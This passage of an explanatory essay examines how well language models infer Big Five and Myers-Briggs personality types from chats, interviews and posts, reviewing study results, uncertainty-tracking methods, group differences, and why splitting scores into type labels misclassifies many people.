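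Much of the improvement came from errors cancelling out. GPT-4o's average ratings for "Is generally trusting" and "Tends to find fault with others" were wrong by 0.33 and 0.23 points in the same direction. Reversing the second rating to score agreeableness also reversed its error, so the trait score was wrong by only 0.05. For neuroticism, the two errors were 0.57 and 1.14 points in opposite directions. Reversing one rating put both errors in the same direction, so the trait score was wrong by 0.85.

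A smaller average error does not mean the model can tell people apart. A program that gave everyone the group's average score would have an average error of zero but would be useless. For individual statements, correlations with people's own answers ranged only from −0.22 to 0.26.

Zhu and colleagues may have made the task harder by removing punctuation and common words, such as those that search engines often ignore, from the transcripts. Many standard lists of these words include "I" and "not". If such a list also included "didn't", Nadia's "I didn't see anyone" would become "see anyone", which suggests the opposite.

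*AI YOU Town* found that asking newer models for brief evidence from the text before the personality scores did not improve the scores. On Reddit posts, GPT-5.4's average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.268 with a direct prompt and 0.270 with the prompt that asked for evidence first. On student essays, the errors were 0.451 and 0.455.

### What averaging can and cannot repair

A language model may return different scores for the same transcript, because it usually chooses its words with some randomness. Three runs might put Nadia's neuroticism at 3.1, 3.9 and 3.5, which average 3.5. If the random errors are independent and typically about 0.4 points, the average of *n* runs has a typical random error of

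0.4 / √n

Averaging four runs would halve it to 0.2. Averaging the scores of two models can also help if one tends to score too high and the other too low.

However, averaging cannot remove an error that all the runs or models share. In Zhu and colleagues' direct test, GPT-4o missed the average neuroticism score by 0.985 points and GPT-4o mini missed it by 0.848 in the same direction. Averaging the two would leave an error of 0.92, larger than GPT-4o mini's alone.

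Averaging repeated runs also cannot make up for missing evidence. If ten runs all give Nadia a 3 for openness, the model may only be making the same safe guess each time.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

AI YOU, the system presented in *AI YOU Town*, combines a language model with two statistical methods for handling uncertainty. The language model gives each trait score a confidence from 0 to 1. Its prompt includes an instruction to return no score for a trait when there is too little evidence.

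The first method is Bayesian updating. The system starts with an estimate and a measure of how uncertain it is, then adjusts both when new evidence arrives. Strong evidence moves the estimate further than weak evidence. AI YOU expresses uncertainty as a variance, the square of the typical error, and gives each new score a variance of

v = 1 − confidence, but at least 0.001

The new estimate is the average of the old estimate and the new score, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance. The new variance is 1 divided by the sum of the two weights.

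Suppose the system initially estimates Nadia's extraversion at 0.50, with a variance of 0.20. The language model rates her Saturday 0.8 and her Sunday 0.2, with more confidence in the Saturday rating.

| Evidence | Score | Confidence | Variance of score | New estimate | New variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Saturday with friends | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
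| Sunday alone | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

For the second update, the old estimate has a weight of 1 / 0.10 = 10 and the new score has a weight of 1 / 0.40 = 2.5:

(10 × 0.65 + 2.5 × 0.2) / 12.5 = 0.56

The final variance corresponds to a typical error of √0.08 ≈ 0.28. A 95% interval extends about twice that far on either side of 0.56, which covers almost the whole scale. The system could report "0.56", but the interval is so wide that this estimate gives little information about how extraverted Nadia is.

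The formula has two weaknesses. First, the variance fell after the second answer, although that answer contradicted the first and arguably should have made the system less certain. Second, the formula relies on the language model's own confidence. If the model had been fully confident about Sunday, that score would have had a weight of 1,000 and the estimate would have dropped to 0.20. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* cites earlier research in which ChatGPT-4's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy.

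The second method, conformal prediction, uses past errors to decide how wide a range of answers to report. AI YOU divides each trait scale into bins and is designed to report a range that includes the correct bin 90% of the time. The developers first run the system on people whose scores they know. For each person, they calculate the error as 1 minus the probability the system gave the correct bin, so a larger number means a worse prediction.

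Suppose they do this for 99 people and sort the results from smallest to largest. The 90th result is 0.80. For a new person, the system then includes every bin with a probability of at least 0.20, because 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Nadia's probabilities for extraversion might be as follows:

| Very low | Low | Middle | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

The system would report "middle or high". This step, called calibration, adjusts the reported range to the system's actual record. The 90% is an average across people, so the range may be wrong more often for some groups. It also depends on new users resembling the people in the calibration data. A system calibrated on Reddit posts might miss the 90% target in conversations about weekends.

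In the tests, the ranges included the correct bin 92.1% to 97.6% of the time, depending on the model and the texts. They contained 2.3 to 2.9 bins on average. On a five-bin scale, a range of 2.9 bins would cover more than half of the scale.

With GPT-5.4, the complete system only slightly reduced the average error in its scores, from 0.268 to 0.265 on Reddit posts and from 0.451 to 0.438 on essays. The essay writers were labelled only as low (0) or high (1) on each trait, so a program that always answered 0.5 would have had an error of 0.5. Calibration improved more, with the gap between the system's confidence and its accuracy falling from 0.109 to 0.071 on the Reddit posts.

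These tests presented each text as a single-turn conversation, so they provide little evidence of how well the updating works over a long chat, where a person may contradict herself or mention the same event several times.

A system that tracks uncertainty can also withhold a label. It could call Nadia an extravert only if every bin in her range were high or very high. Since her range includes the middle, it would leave the label out or ask her another question. It would return no score for openness. PsyDI also asks further questions, but it must eventually choose between E and I.

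## How closely inferred traits match psychological tests

Studies find that agreement between inferred and self-report scores ranges from none to about the level found between people's self-ratings and ratings by those who know them well. Agreement depends largely on what people talk about and whether developers trained the software to infer personality.

### One chatbot with three different instructions

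Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, had 566 Americans each send 15 messages to GPT-4 in February 2024. The researchers randomly gave the chatbot one of three instructions: to get to know the user and secretly rate their Big Five traits, to get to know the user as if meeting for the first time, or to be a helpful assistant. They told some participants to talk to the chatbot as they would to a new acquaintance and others to use it as they usually would.

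Afterwards, everyone filled in the 60-item BFI-2. GPT-4 then read each transcript and rated the user's five traits from 1 to 5. It did this three times, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The table shows how these scores correlated with the self-reports, averaged over the two groups of users.

| Trait | Told to assess | Told to get acquainted | Ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
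| Conscientiousness | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Extraversion | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Agreeableness | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Neuroticism | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

A correlation of 0.44 means the inferred scores would account for about a fifth of the variation in the self-reports, while a correlation of 0.12 means they would account for about 1%. All three conditions used the same model, questionnaire and number of messages, so the difference must come from the chatbot's instruction and the conversation it led to. For example, a chatbot gets better evidence of extraversion by asking how someone spends a free evening than by fixing their spreadsheet.

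The researchers' instructions to users made no significant difference. But each of the six groups had only about 94 people, so the figures for single traits are rough. For agreeableness, the assessing chatbot reached 0.47 with people told to hold a conversation (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.62) and 0.25 with people who used it as they liked (0.05 to 0.42), and these intervals overlap.

The users did not seem to mind the more probing questions. They rated the assessing chatbot about as natural, pleasant and engaging as the one meant only to get acquainted with them, and more natural than the assistant.

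Two of the researchers, Peters and Matz, had earlier used the same kind of prompting on existing text. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), they gave ChatGPT the 200 most recent Facebook updates from each of 1,000 adults who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. The inferred scores had an average correlation of 0.29 with the questionnaire scores. Fifteen messages to a chatbot that asks suitable questions may therefore reveal more about personality than 200 updates on whatever came to mind.

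### Long interviews and weak agreement

Longer conversations do not always help. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) uses interviews with 555 American adults, a much larger set than the 102 interviews in Zhu and colleagues' earlier study. Of the 555, 518 had also completed the ten-item BFI-10. The participants were firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults. Most described the previous day and then difficult or happy events in their lives. The transcripts average 2,955 words.

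The first version of the study, from July 2025, tested GPT-4.1 mini and models from Meta and DeepSeek. The December version, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, added GPT-5 mini. The highest correlation between inferred and tested scores in either version was 0.27, for the single statement "tends to be lazy". Laziness may be easier to judge because people readily admit to putting things off. The highest correlation for a whole trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness.

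The models were far more consistent than accurate. The researchers had one model rate 50 of the people three times, with the parts of each interview in a different order each time. They measured agreement among the three ratings with an intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when each person gets nearly the same score every time. The table compares this figure with the highest correlation between any of the three original models' ratings and people's own answers.

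| Statement | Agreement between runs | Best correlation with self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Is outgoing, sociable | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| Does a thorough job | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| Is generally trusting | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| Gets nervous easily | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Tends to be lazy | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Has few artistic interests | 0.61 | −0.01 |

The ratings for "is outgoing, sociable" hardly changed from run to run, but they had no useful relation to how outgoing people said they were. The statement whose ratings best matched people's self-reports was one of the least repeatable. A developer who checks only whether the software repeats its answers would therefore trust the wrong ratings.

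Agreement between different models can mislead in the same way. The three models' neuroticism scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.76, but none correlated above 0.15 with the self-reports. The models apparently inferred similar levels of neuroticism from the same stories, but those levels did not match how people described themselves.

One participant described a week full of recruitment events, group activities and time with friends. The software inferred an extraversion score of 4.5, but the participant's self-report score was 2.0. Zhu and colleagues think the software treated a busy week as evidence of a lasting trait. This error is easy to make because the interview questions were mainly about particular days and events.

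The researchers also tried asking for step-by-step reasoning before the scores, which made little difference. However, the "zero-shot" prompt printed in the July version lists the same three reasoning steps as the other prompt, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether reasoning helps.

### Worse than guessing the average

Some of these scores were further from the self-reports than a guess that ignored the interview would have been. Error is usually measured as the square root of the average squared error. If a program gives everyone the group's average score, this error equals the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread, so an error larger than the standard deviation is worse than that guess.

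*Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard deviations for the same 518 people. The table lists them next to errors that the 2025 study reports for GPT-4.1 mini.

| Trait | Error when guessing the average | Error of GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 1.13 | 1.63 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.30 | 1.59 |
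| Neuroticism | 1.23 | 1.46 |
| Extraversion | 1.09 | 1.19 |
| Openness | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The guess is more accurate in every row. The extraversion figure comes from a test that used only the first 100 words of each interview, while the other figures come from full interviews.

A large part of the error came from scores that were too high. The models rated far more people as highly agreeable and conscientious than the questionnaires did. A developer who knew the size of this bias could subtract it, but the gain would be small. With a correlation of 0.25, even perfectly adjusted conscientiousness scores would have a typical error of

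1.30 × √(1 − 0.25²) ≈ 1.26

which is only 3% better than giving everyone the average.

### Training on interviews with known scores

The 2026 study also tested whether training helps. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the interviews together with the people's questionnaire scores, then tested it on the other 20%, about 104 people. They did this twice with the same settings. They also tried a simpler method in which another OpenAI model, text-embedding-3-large, turned each interview into a list of 3,072 numbers and a regression learned to predict the scores from them. For comparison, they prompted GPT-5 mini without any training. These are the correlations with the self-reports:

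| Trait | GPT-5 mini, prompted | Regression | GPT-4.1 mini, first run | GPT-4.1 mini, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.03 | 0.06 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Agreeableness | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

The gain for conscientiousness and agreeableness is very large. If it holds up, the interviews contained plenty of evidence about these traits that the prompted models failed to use. Results for extraversion varied a lot between two identical training runs, and neither the regression nor the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini could predict openness. A fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language encoder related to BERT, did better on openness, reaching 0.25 to 0.26.

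The highest figures warrant caution for several reasons. The friends and partners in Soto and John's study knew the students well and rated them on a full-length questionnaire, yet they averaged only 0.56. It would be surprising if software did much better after one interview.

The software may also have learned to recognise which group a participant belongs to. The sample combines five earlier studies, which used different questions. If firefighters, for example, differ from trauma patients in average conscientiousness, a trained model can improve its predictions by detecting talk about fires. It would then be predicting a group's average score, and the correlation could fall sharply within any one group. The published correlations pool all five groups, so they do not rule this out.

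Oddly, a smaller version of the regression did not improve with more training data. Its average correlation was 0.31 after training on 82 people and 0.27 after training on 414. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because they did not tune the regression's settings. They also split the data into training and test sets only once, so the results may depend on who was in the test group.

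The figures also changed before publication. In the abstract of Zhu and colleagues' submitted manuscript, every correlation is below 0.26, including those from a regression using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. In the published article, the correlation for conscientiousness with the same encoder is 0.48.

*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also found that training helps when it compared several ways of scoring a large sample of open-ended answers. Scores from fine-tuned models agreed most with self-reports and zero-shot scores agreed least, although every method showed some validity.

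Maharjan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction*, found that trained models beat zero-shot GPT-4o by an average of 45% on Reddit posts. But the researchers treated about 935,000 posts by at most 1,568 people as independent samples. If posts by the same person were in both the training and test data, the trained models could have done well partly by recognising that person's topics and style.

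### People's own ChatGPT histories

In the chat and interview studies, people talked because a researcher had asked them to. They might reveal more when they turn to a chatbot with a real problem. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) therefore collected 62,090 ChatGPT chats from the logs of 668 people. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base to sort users into one of three classes for each trait.

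The researchers report that the models did better than random "in multiple cases". Their main example is extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy improved by "+44% relative to the baseline". This does not mean that the model was right 44% of the time, or that its accuracy rose by 44 percentage points. A relative improvement is

(accuracy − baseline) / baseline

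If the three classes are equally common, random guessing is right 33.3% of the time. A 44% improvement over that gives an accuracy of 33.3% × 1.44 ≈ 48%, so the model would still be wrong about slightly more than half of the people. With a baseline of 40%, the same improvement would give about 58%.

Desmarais (2026), in the news article *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports a different figure, an accuracy of up to 61%. Accuracy was highest for agreeableness and emotional stability and lowest for conscientiousness. The figure is hard to judge without a baseline. If 60% of people fell into the middle category for a trait, a program that always answered "middle" would be right 60% of the time without distinguishing one person from another. "Up to" also means that 61% is the best of many results.

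The study still supports Peters and colleagues' finding that the topic matters. GPT-4 could infer very little from ordinary requests for help, while a much smaller model did better than guessing when it had chats about relationships and personal reflection. Desmarais adds that the model did better with longer chat histories. A company that keeps years of such chats has far more evidence than the 15 messages in Peters and colleagues' experiment.

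### Studies that found closer agreement

The most favourable recent evidence for prompting comes from *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026). One group of participants said aloud whatever came to mind, and another recorded short daily video diaries. Seven commercial language models then scored the transcripts without special training. According to *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, a University of Michigan news release about the study, the models had to answer personality questions the way each person would.

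The scores agreed with the self-reports about as well as, or better than, several established benchmarks, including the usual agreement between people's self-ratings and their acquaintances' ratings of them, and the results of programs trained specifically for the task. Some models did better than others, but the average of all seven models' scores agreed best.

The inferred scores were also related to daily behaviour and mental health. This evidence is valuable because it does not depend only on how well people describe their own personalities. However, someone who talks about stress in a diary may get a high neuroticism score and also report a stressful day. Part of the relation could therefore reflect what people said about that day rather than their lasting traits.

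The study did not test whether AI understands people better than their close family and friends do. The news release opens by suggesting that AI may do so, and acknowledges further down that this was not tested. The researchers compared their results with typical figures for friends and family, not with ratings from the participants' own friends. The study included a little over 160 people. Even if they had all been in one group, a correlation of 0.40 would have had a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.52.

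*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* used a similar method to rate symptoms of mental illness. The scores correlated with self-reports at 0.42 on average, close to the 0.43 to 0.45 that earlier research found between people's self-ratings and ratings by others who knew them. Although symptoms are not personality traits, the result makes it more plausible that short diaries contain this much information.

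Trained chatbots had shown promise at inferring personality before researchers began prompting large language models to do it. Lubag (2024), in *Understanding ourselves through AI*, describes a study by Fan and colleagues in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* that tested a chatbot on 1,444 undergraduates, using machine-learning algorithms to infer their traits from what they typed. Lubag reports that the chatbot inferred these traits effectively. Because the algorithms were trained on data, the study is better evidence for training than for zero-shot prompting.

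*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* compared its chat-based scores with a 50-item questionnaire in only 33 participants. With a sample that small, a correlation of 0.40 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.65, which ranges from almost no agreement with the questionnaire to strong agreement.

### Why the results differ

The table lists the studies that report correlations for the Big Five. The figures are not strictly comparable because some are averages and others are the highest or lowest result.

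| Study | Text and model | Items in questionnaire | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | 15-message chats, GPT-4 | 60 | averages of 0.12 to 0.44 |
| Peters and Matz | Facebook updates, ChatGPT | 100 | average of 0.29 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | interviews, four prompted models | 10 | 0.27 at most |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | same interviews, prompted GPT-5 mini | 10 | −0.09 to 0.16 |
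| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | same interviews, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | −0.14 to 0.72 |

Peters and colleagues' experiment gives the clearest evidence that what a person talks about affects how closely inferred traits match test scores, because it changed only the chatbot's instruction. The subject of conversation may also help explain the gap between Wright and colleagues' results and those of Zhu and colleagues. People who say whatever comes to mind choose their own subjects, and that choice may reveal something about their personality. But even calm people will talk about fear if an interviewer asks about a frightening event.

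Personality estimates from very short texts match test scores poorly. When Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini only the first 100 words of each interview, most correlations were below 0.06. With the first 1,000 words, they rose to 0.22 for agreeableness and 0.21 for conscientiousness. The full interviews, almost three times as long on average, did not raise the correlations further.

Zhu and colleagues removed punctuation and common words such as "not" from the interviews in both the 2025 study of 518 people and the earlier study of 102. This may have reduced accuracy somewhat, but it is probably not the main problem. The 2026 study kept the interviews in conversational form, including the interviewer's questions, and GPT-5 mini still did badly when prompted.

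In the 2025 study, GPT-5 mini judged personality no better than the older GPT-4.1 mini, so a newer model is not automatically a better judge. But both are small, cheap models, and GPT-5 mini dates from August 2025. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which might pick up subtler evidence of personality, although a chat about spreadsheets would still contain little of it.

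**Whether the researchers average several models.** Suppose that *k* models each correlate with the self-reports at *r*, and with one another at *c*. If their scores are equally spread out, the average correlates with the self-reports at

r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

With seven models, *r* = 0.30 and *c* = 0.60, this gives 0.37. If the models agreed more closely, with *c* = 0.76, the result would be 0.34. If *r* is 0, as for some traits in the interview study, the result is 0 for any number of models.

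*Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* used Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o to score Facebook posts from two consecutive years for personality traits. Averaging the scores over both models and both years gave the best results, but generally by a small margin. Even after correction for noise in the questionnaire, correlations with questionnaire scores ranged only from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness.

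### Confident scores from thin evidence

Language models often give definite trait scores after only a few sentences, when a careful human judge would decline to rate most traits. In the 100-word test, GPT-4.1 mini rated more than 200 people as high in openness, but only about 50 scored high on the self-report questionnaires. Its scores in that test were almost unrelated to the questionnaire scores.

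Instructions do not reliably prevent this. Zhu and colleagues' prompt for rating single statements told the models to use only what the person had expressed, and defined a 3 as "neutral or unclear". The models still chose the middle of the scale less often than people did when rating themselves, and tended to choose the ends.

Asking the model for a confidence figure, another possible safeguard, may be unreliable. In *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, Piastra and Catellani had ChatGPT 4 give each trait a score and a confidence from 0 to 1. The model was moderately able to infer traits but poor at identifying when a text was unsuitable or too unrepresentative for the task. A system that relies on these figures may present a guess from one sentence as confidently as a judgement from a long conversation.

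The design of a prompt can make this worse. Peters and colleagues' scoring prompt required GPT-4 to return five whole numbers and nothing else, so it could not indicate that a user who had only asked for a recipe had revealed nothing about neuroticism. Across all the conversations, its neuroticism scores averaged about 1.6 points too low on a scale from 1 to 5, possibly because it treated a lack of visible anxiety as evidence of calm.

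### Differences between groups of people

A system can be reasonably accurate overall and still make larger errors for some groups. Peters and colleagues compared errors by gender, age, race, education and income. For each person, they subtracted the self-report score from the inferred score, so a negative number means the system's score was too low. The table shows the largest differences between groups.

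| Trait | Groups compared | Average errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | women / men | −1.44 / −1.68 |
| Neuroticism | under 37 / 37 and over | −1.75 / −1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | under 37 / 37 and over | −0.87 / −1.18 |
| Extraversion | under 37 / 37 and over | −1.10 / −1.34 |
| Neuroticism | income under $50,000 / over $50,000 | −1.69 / −1.45 |

The age differences may arise because software gives everyone similar scores. Older people generally describe themselves as more conscientious and less neurotic than younger people do, so similar scores would underestimate older people's conscientiousness and younger people's neuroticism the most, as the table shows.

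That explanation does not account for the gender difference. Women usually report more neuroticism than men, so if the software gave everyone similar scores, it would underestimate women more. Here it underestimated men more, so the gap between women and men was 0.24 points larger in the inferred scores than in the self-reports. The software may have exaggerated a real difference, or women may have expressed their worries more openly in the chats.

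The researchers also compared the correlations within each group. Two of the 25 comparisons were statistically significant, both between income groups. For conscientiousness, the correlation was 0.24 among people earning less than $50,000 and 0.06 among those earning more. For agreeableness, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.14. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 25 comparisons, so this is weak evidence. The correlations for all five traits were also lower among people with a college education, though none of those differences was significant by itself.

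Peters and colleagues found no significant differences by race, but they had to combine everyone who was not White into one group, which could hide larger errors for one ethnic group. They call all these results preliminary. In the earlier Facebook study, Peters and Matz found smaller errors for women and younger people on several traits. Wright and colleagues' study does not show whether its more favourable results hold equally across age, gender and race.

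### The limits of self-reports

Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the questionnaires, especially one as short as the BFI-10. Researchers estimate this noise with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when answers to the statements for the same trait agree. In the interview study, it ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness. If alpha is taken as the questionnaire's reliability, even a perfect judge of the underlying trait could not be expected to correlate with the scores above its square root:

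- **Openness:** √0.429 ≈ 0.65
- **Conscientiousness:** √0.693 ≈ 0.83

Dividing a correlation by this ceiling roughly estimates what it would be with a noise-free questionnaire. GPT-4.1 mini's 0.25 for conscientiousness would rise to 0.30, so questionnaire noise explains only a small part of the poor results, and it cannot explain correlations near zero. The same correction would raise the fine-tuned model's 0.72 to 0.86, which is another reason to check that result with new people.

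Alpha may somewhat understate the BFI-10's reliability, because two statements can cover different sides of a trait and a person can reasonably answer them differently. The 60-item BFI-2 is much less noisy. Students' scores on it correlated at about 0.8 with their scores eight weeks later, so noise in the questionnaire cannot explain most of the gap between Peters and colleagues' 0.44 and a perfect match.

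A better questionnaire would still measure only how people see themselves. Someone may believe they are patient while everyone around them disagrees. If software rates that person as impatient, the rating will count as an error in any study that compares it with self-reports, even though it may be correct. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe their inferred scores as predictions of self-reported scores, not as direct measurements of personality.

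They recommend comparing inferred scores with longer questionnaires, reports from the speaker's acquaintances, and actual behaviour. The acquaintances' reports would be especially useful, since word counts predict how observers describe a speaker much better than they predict how speakers describe themselves.

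## What is lost when a score becomes a category, and what wrong categories do

A short calculation from the correlation between inferred and self-report scores shows how often a label such as "introverted" is right.

### How often a high-or-low label is right

The simplest way to make categories is a median split. Suppose a developer splits both the inferred and the self-report scores in this way, and counts a high or low label as right when the two agree. If the two sets of scores together follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then

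share of right labels = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

where arcsin(*r*) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is *r*.

To derive this, measure every score as a distance from the average, in standard deviations. Each inferred score is then a mixture of the self-report score *S* and unrelated noise *E*:

inferred score = *r* × *S* + √(1 − *r*²) × *E*

If we plot each person as a point, with *S* on the horizontal axis and *E* on the vertical axis, the points form a cloud that is equally dense in every direction. A vertical line through the centre separates high self-reports from low ones, and a second line through the centre separates high inferred scores from low ones. The cosine of the angle between the lines is *r*. The labels disagree only for people in the two opposite wedges formed by this angle. For *r* = 0.443, the angle is 63.7°, so the wedges cover 127.4° of the 360° and contain 35.4% of people.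 The labels agree for the other 64.6%.

The table applies the formula to GPT-4's average correlations under the three chatbot instructions that Peters and colleagues compared. The last column is the share for one trait raised to the fifth power.

| Chatbot's instruction | *r* | One label right | All five labels right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (coin toss) | 0 | 50% | 3% |
| Ordinary assistant | 0.117 | 54% | 4.5% |
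| Get acquainted | 0.218 | 57% | 6% |
| Assess personality | 0.443 | 65% | 11% |

Even the chatbot designed to assess people would get at least one of the five labels wrong for nearly nine in ten users.

The last column assumes that errors on different traits are independent. If the errors tend to occur together, for example because the software mistakes a good mood for both extraversion and emotional stability, more people will have all five labels right and more will have several wrong. The formula also assumes that the developer splits each set of scores at its own median. A fixed cut at the middle of the scale can do worse. GPT-4's neuroticism scores in those chats were so low that a cut at 3 would have labeled almost everyone "calm".

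Results from actual high-or-low labels are close to these figures. In *PsyTEx*, Bhandarkar, Wilson and colleagues (2025) gave language models more than 2,400 essays in which people wrote down whatever came to mind. Each writer was labelled high or low on each Big Five trait, based on their questionnaire answers. GPT-4o chose the right label 57% of the time on average, and five other models were right 52% to 55% of the time. By the formula, 57% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. All six models date from 2024 or earlier.

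### The people near the middle

Wrong labels are most common among people with average scores. For someone whose self-report score is *z* standard deviations from the average, the chance of a right label is the area under the bell curve to the left of

*r* × *z* / √(1 − *r*²)

| Distance from the average (*z*) | *r* = 0.443 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 75% |
| 1 | 69% | 91% |
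| 2 | 84% | over 99% |

About 38% of people score within half a standard deviation of the average, so a median split divides the scale where scores are most concentrated. Suppose the median extraversion score is 3.2 and three people score 3.1, 3.3 and 4.9. The first two get opposite labels although their scores are almost identical, while the second and third get the same label despite a much larger difference.

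The split also discards information. If scores are normally distributed, replacing the inferred score with a high-or-low label multiplies its correlation with the self-report by √(2/π), or about 0.80. A correlation of 0.443 falls to 0.35, and the share of variation it accounts for falls by more than a third, from 20% to 12.5%.

A developer could label only people with extreme inferred scores. The percentages in the table also apply when predicting questionnaire scores from inferred ones. With a correlation of 0.443, someone whose inferred score is two standard deviations above the average has an 84% chance of being in the upper half on the questionnaire. But only about one person in 20 scores that far from the average in either direction, so the system would leave nearly everyone unlabelled.

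### Taking a four-letter test twice

The same formula predicts how often people keep their Myers-Briggs type when they retake the test. Here *r* is the correlation between the two sets of scores on one of the four scales. If it is 0.8, a person keeps any one letter 79.5% of the time. If the letters change independently, the chance of keeping all four is

0.795⁴ ≈ 0.40

With a retest correlation of 0.9 on each scale, 54% of people would get the same type when they took the test again. A test can therefore have retest correlations that psychologists consider good and still give about half of its takers a new type.

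Published results are in this range. *A Critique of The Myers Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)* quotes the psychologist David Pittenger, who wrote in 1993 that as many as half of people get a different type after only five weeks. EBSCO's *Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)* cites a 1996 study in which 50% got the same type when retested within nine months.

The test's publisher, The Myers-Briggs Company, reports almost the same figure. In its sample of 1,721 people who retook the current version within 15 weeks, the correlations between first and second scores on each scale were 0.81 to 0.86, and about half the people kept all four letters. The formula gives 43% for those correlations. The observed figure is probably higher because the test does not cut each scale at the group's median. When most people fall on one side of a cut, fewer people are close enough to cross it on a retest.

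The company replies to critics that random placement would give people the same type only one time in 16, or 6.25%, so 50% is eight times better than chance. It adds that about 90% of people keep at least three letters, and that the letter that changes is usually the one that was least clear the first time. It also objects that nobody holds other personality tests to this standard, since no one reports how often a whole set of Big Five categories stays the same.

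Beating chance is a very low bar, because almost any test that measures something will do so. The point about unclear letters is right, and it matches the calculation for people near the middle. The last objection is also fair. If a developer splits Big Five scores into high and low, and each scale has a retest correlation of 0.8, only 32% of people will keep all five labels when they retake the test. The instability therefore comes mainly from cutting several continuous scales in two, rather than from the MBTI's questions, and any test that does this will have the same problem.

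People are less likely to keep the same type over a longer interval. On an older version of the MBTI, the company reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 after a month but 0.57 to 0.81 after four years. If all four scales were at the bottom or top of those ranges, 63% or 72% of people would keep their type after a month, and 23% or 41% after four years. A chatbot that saves "INFP" in its memory and still uses it years later may therefore be relying on a type the user would no longer be assigned.

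The company also says that people should never receive only the four letters. They should read a description of the type, discuss it with a trained practitioner or work through an online feedback session, and then decide for themselves which type fits best. Software that infers a type from a chat and passes it straight to an image generator skips these steps.

### Why one hump does not support types

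MBTI scores form a single hump, close to a normal distribution, according to *Myers Briggs Criticisms*, a reply to the test's critics from the commercial website Team Technology. Clearer Thinking, which publishes online personality tests, likewise found roughly bell-shaped curves for most traits, with most people near the middle. If people came in two kinds, introverts and extraverts, their scores should form two humps, and a cut through the dip between them would misplace few people because few would score near it.

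Scores that form a single hump can still come from two types of people. Two equally large, bell-shaped groups merge into one hump if their averages are no more than two standard deviations apart. But even at that distance, a cut halfway between the averages would put 16% of people in the wrong group, so a score could not reliably show which type a person belonged to.

Defenders of the test answer this in different ways. Team Technology cites Carl Jung, whose theory inspired the MBTI, as saying that any classification should have three groups, with the largest in the middle. That fits the data, but the test has no letter for the middle group. The Myers & Briggs Foundation, in *Reliability and Validity of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator® Instrument*, replies that the letters record which side a person prefers, not how much of that preference the person has. The test does report how clear each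 preference is. *MBTI myths infographic*, from the test's publisher (then called CPP), lists the grades as slight, moderate, clear and very clear. A developer who uses types could at least store that grade and ignore any letter marked "slight".

Types do have practical advantages. The Myers-Briggs Company calls them a common language for describing differences between people, and four letters are easier to remember than five decimals. No type is meant to be better than another, which makes people less defensive. A developer needs only 16 sets of instructions for the generator, one for each type. The letters also carry some of the same information as the Big Five. In an analysis of seven samples that the company cites, the correlations after correction for measurement noise were 0.79 between the two extraversion scales, 0.65 between sensing–intuition and openness, 0.53 between judging–perceiving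 and conscientiousness, and 0.42 between thinking–feeling and agreeableness.

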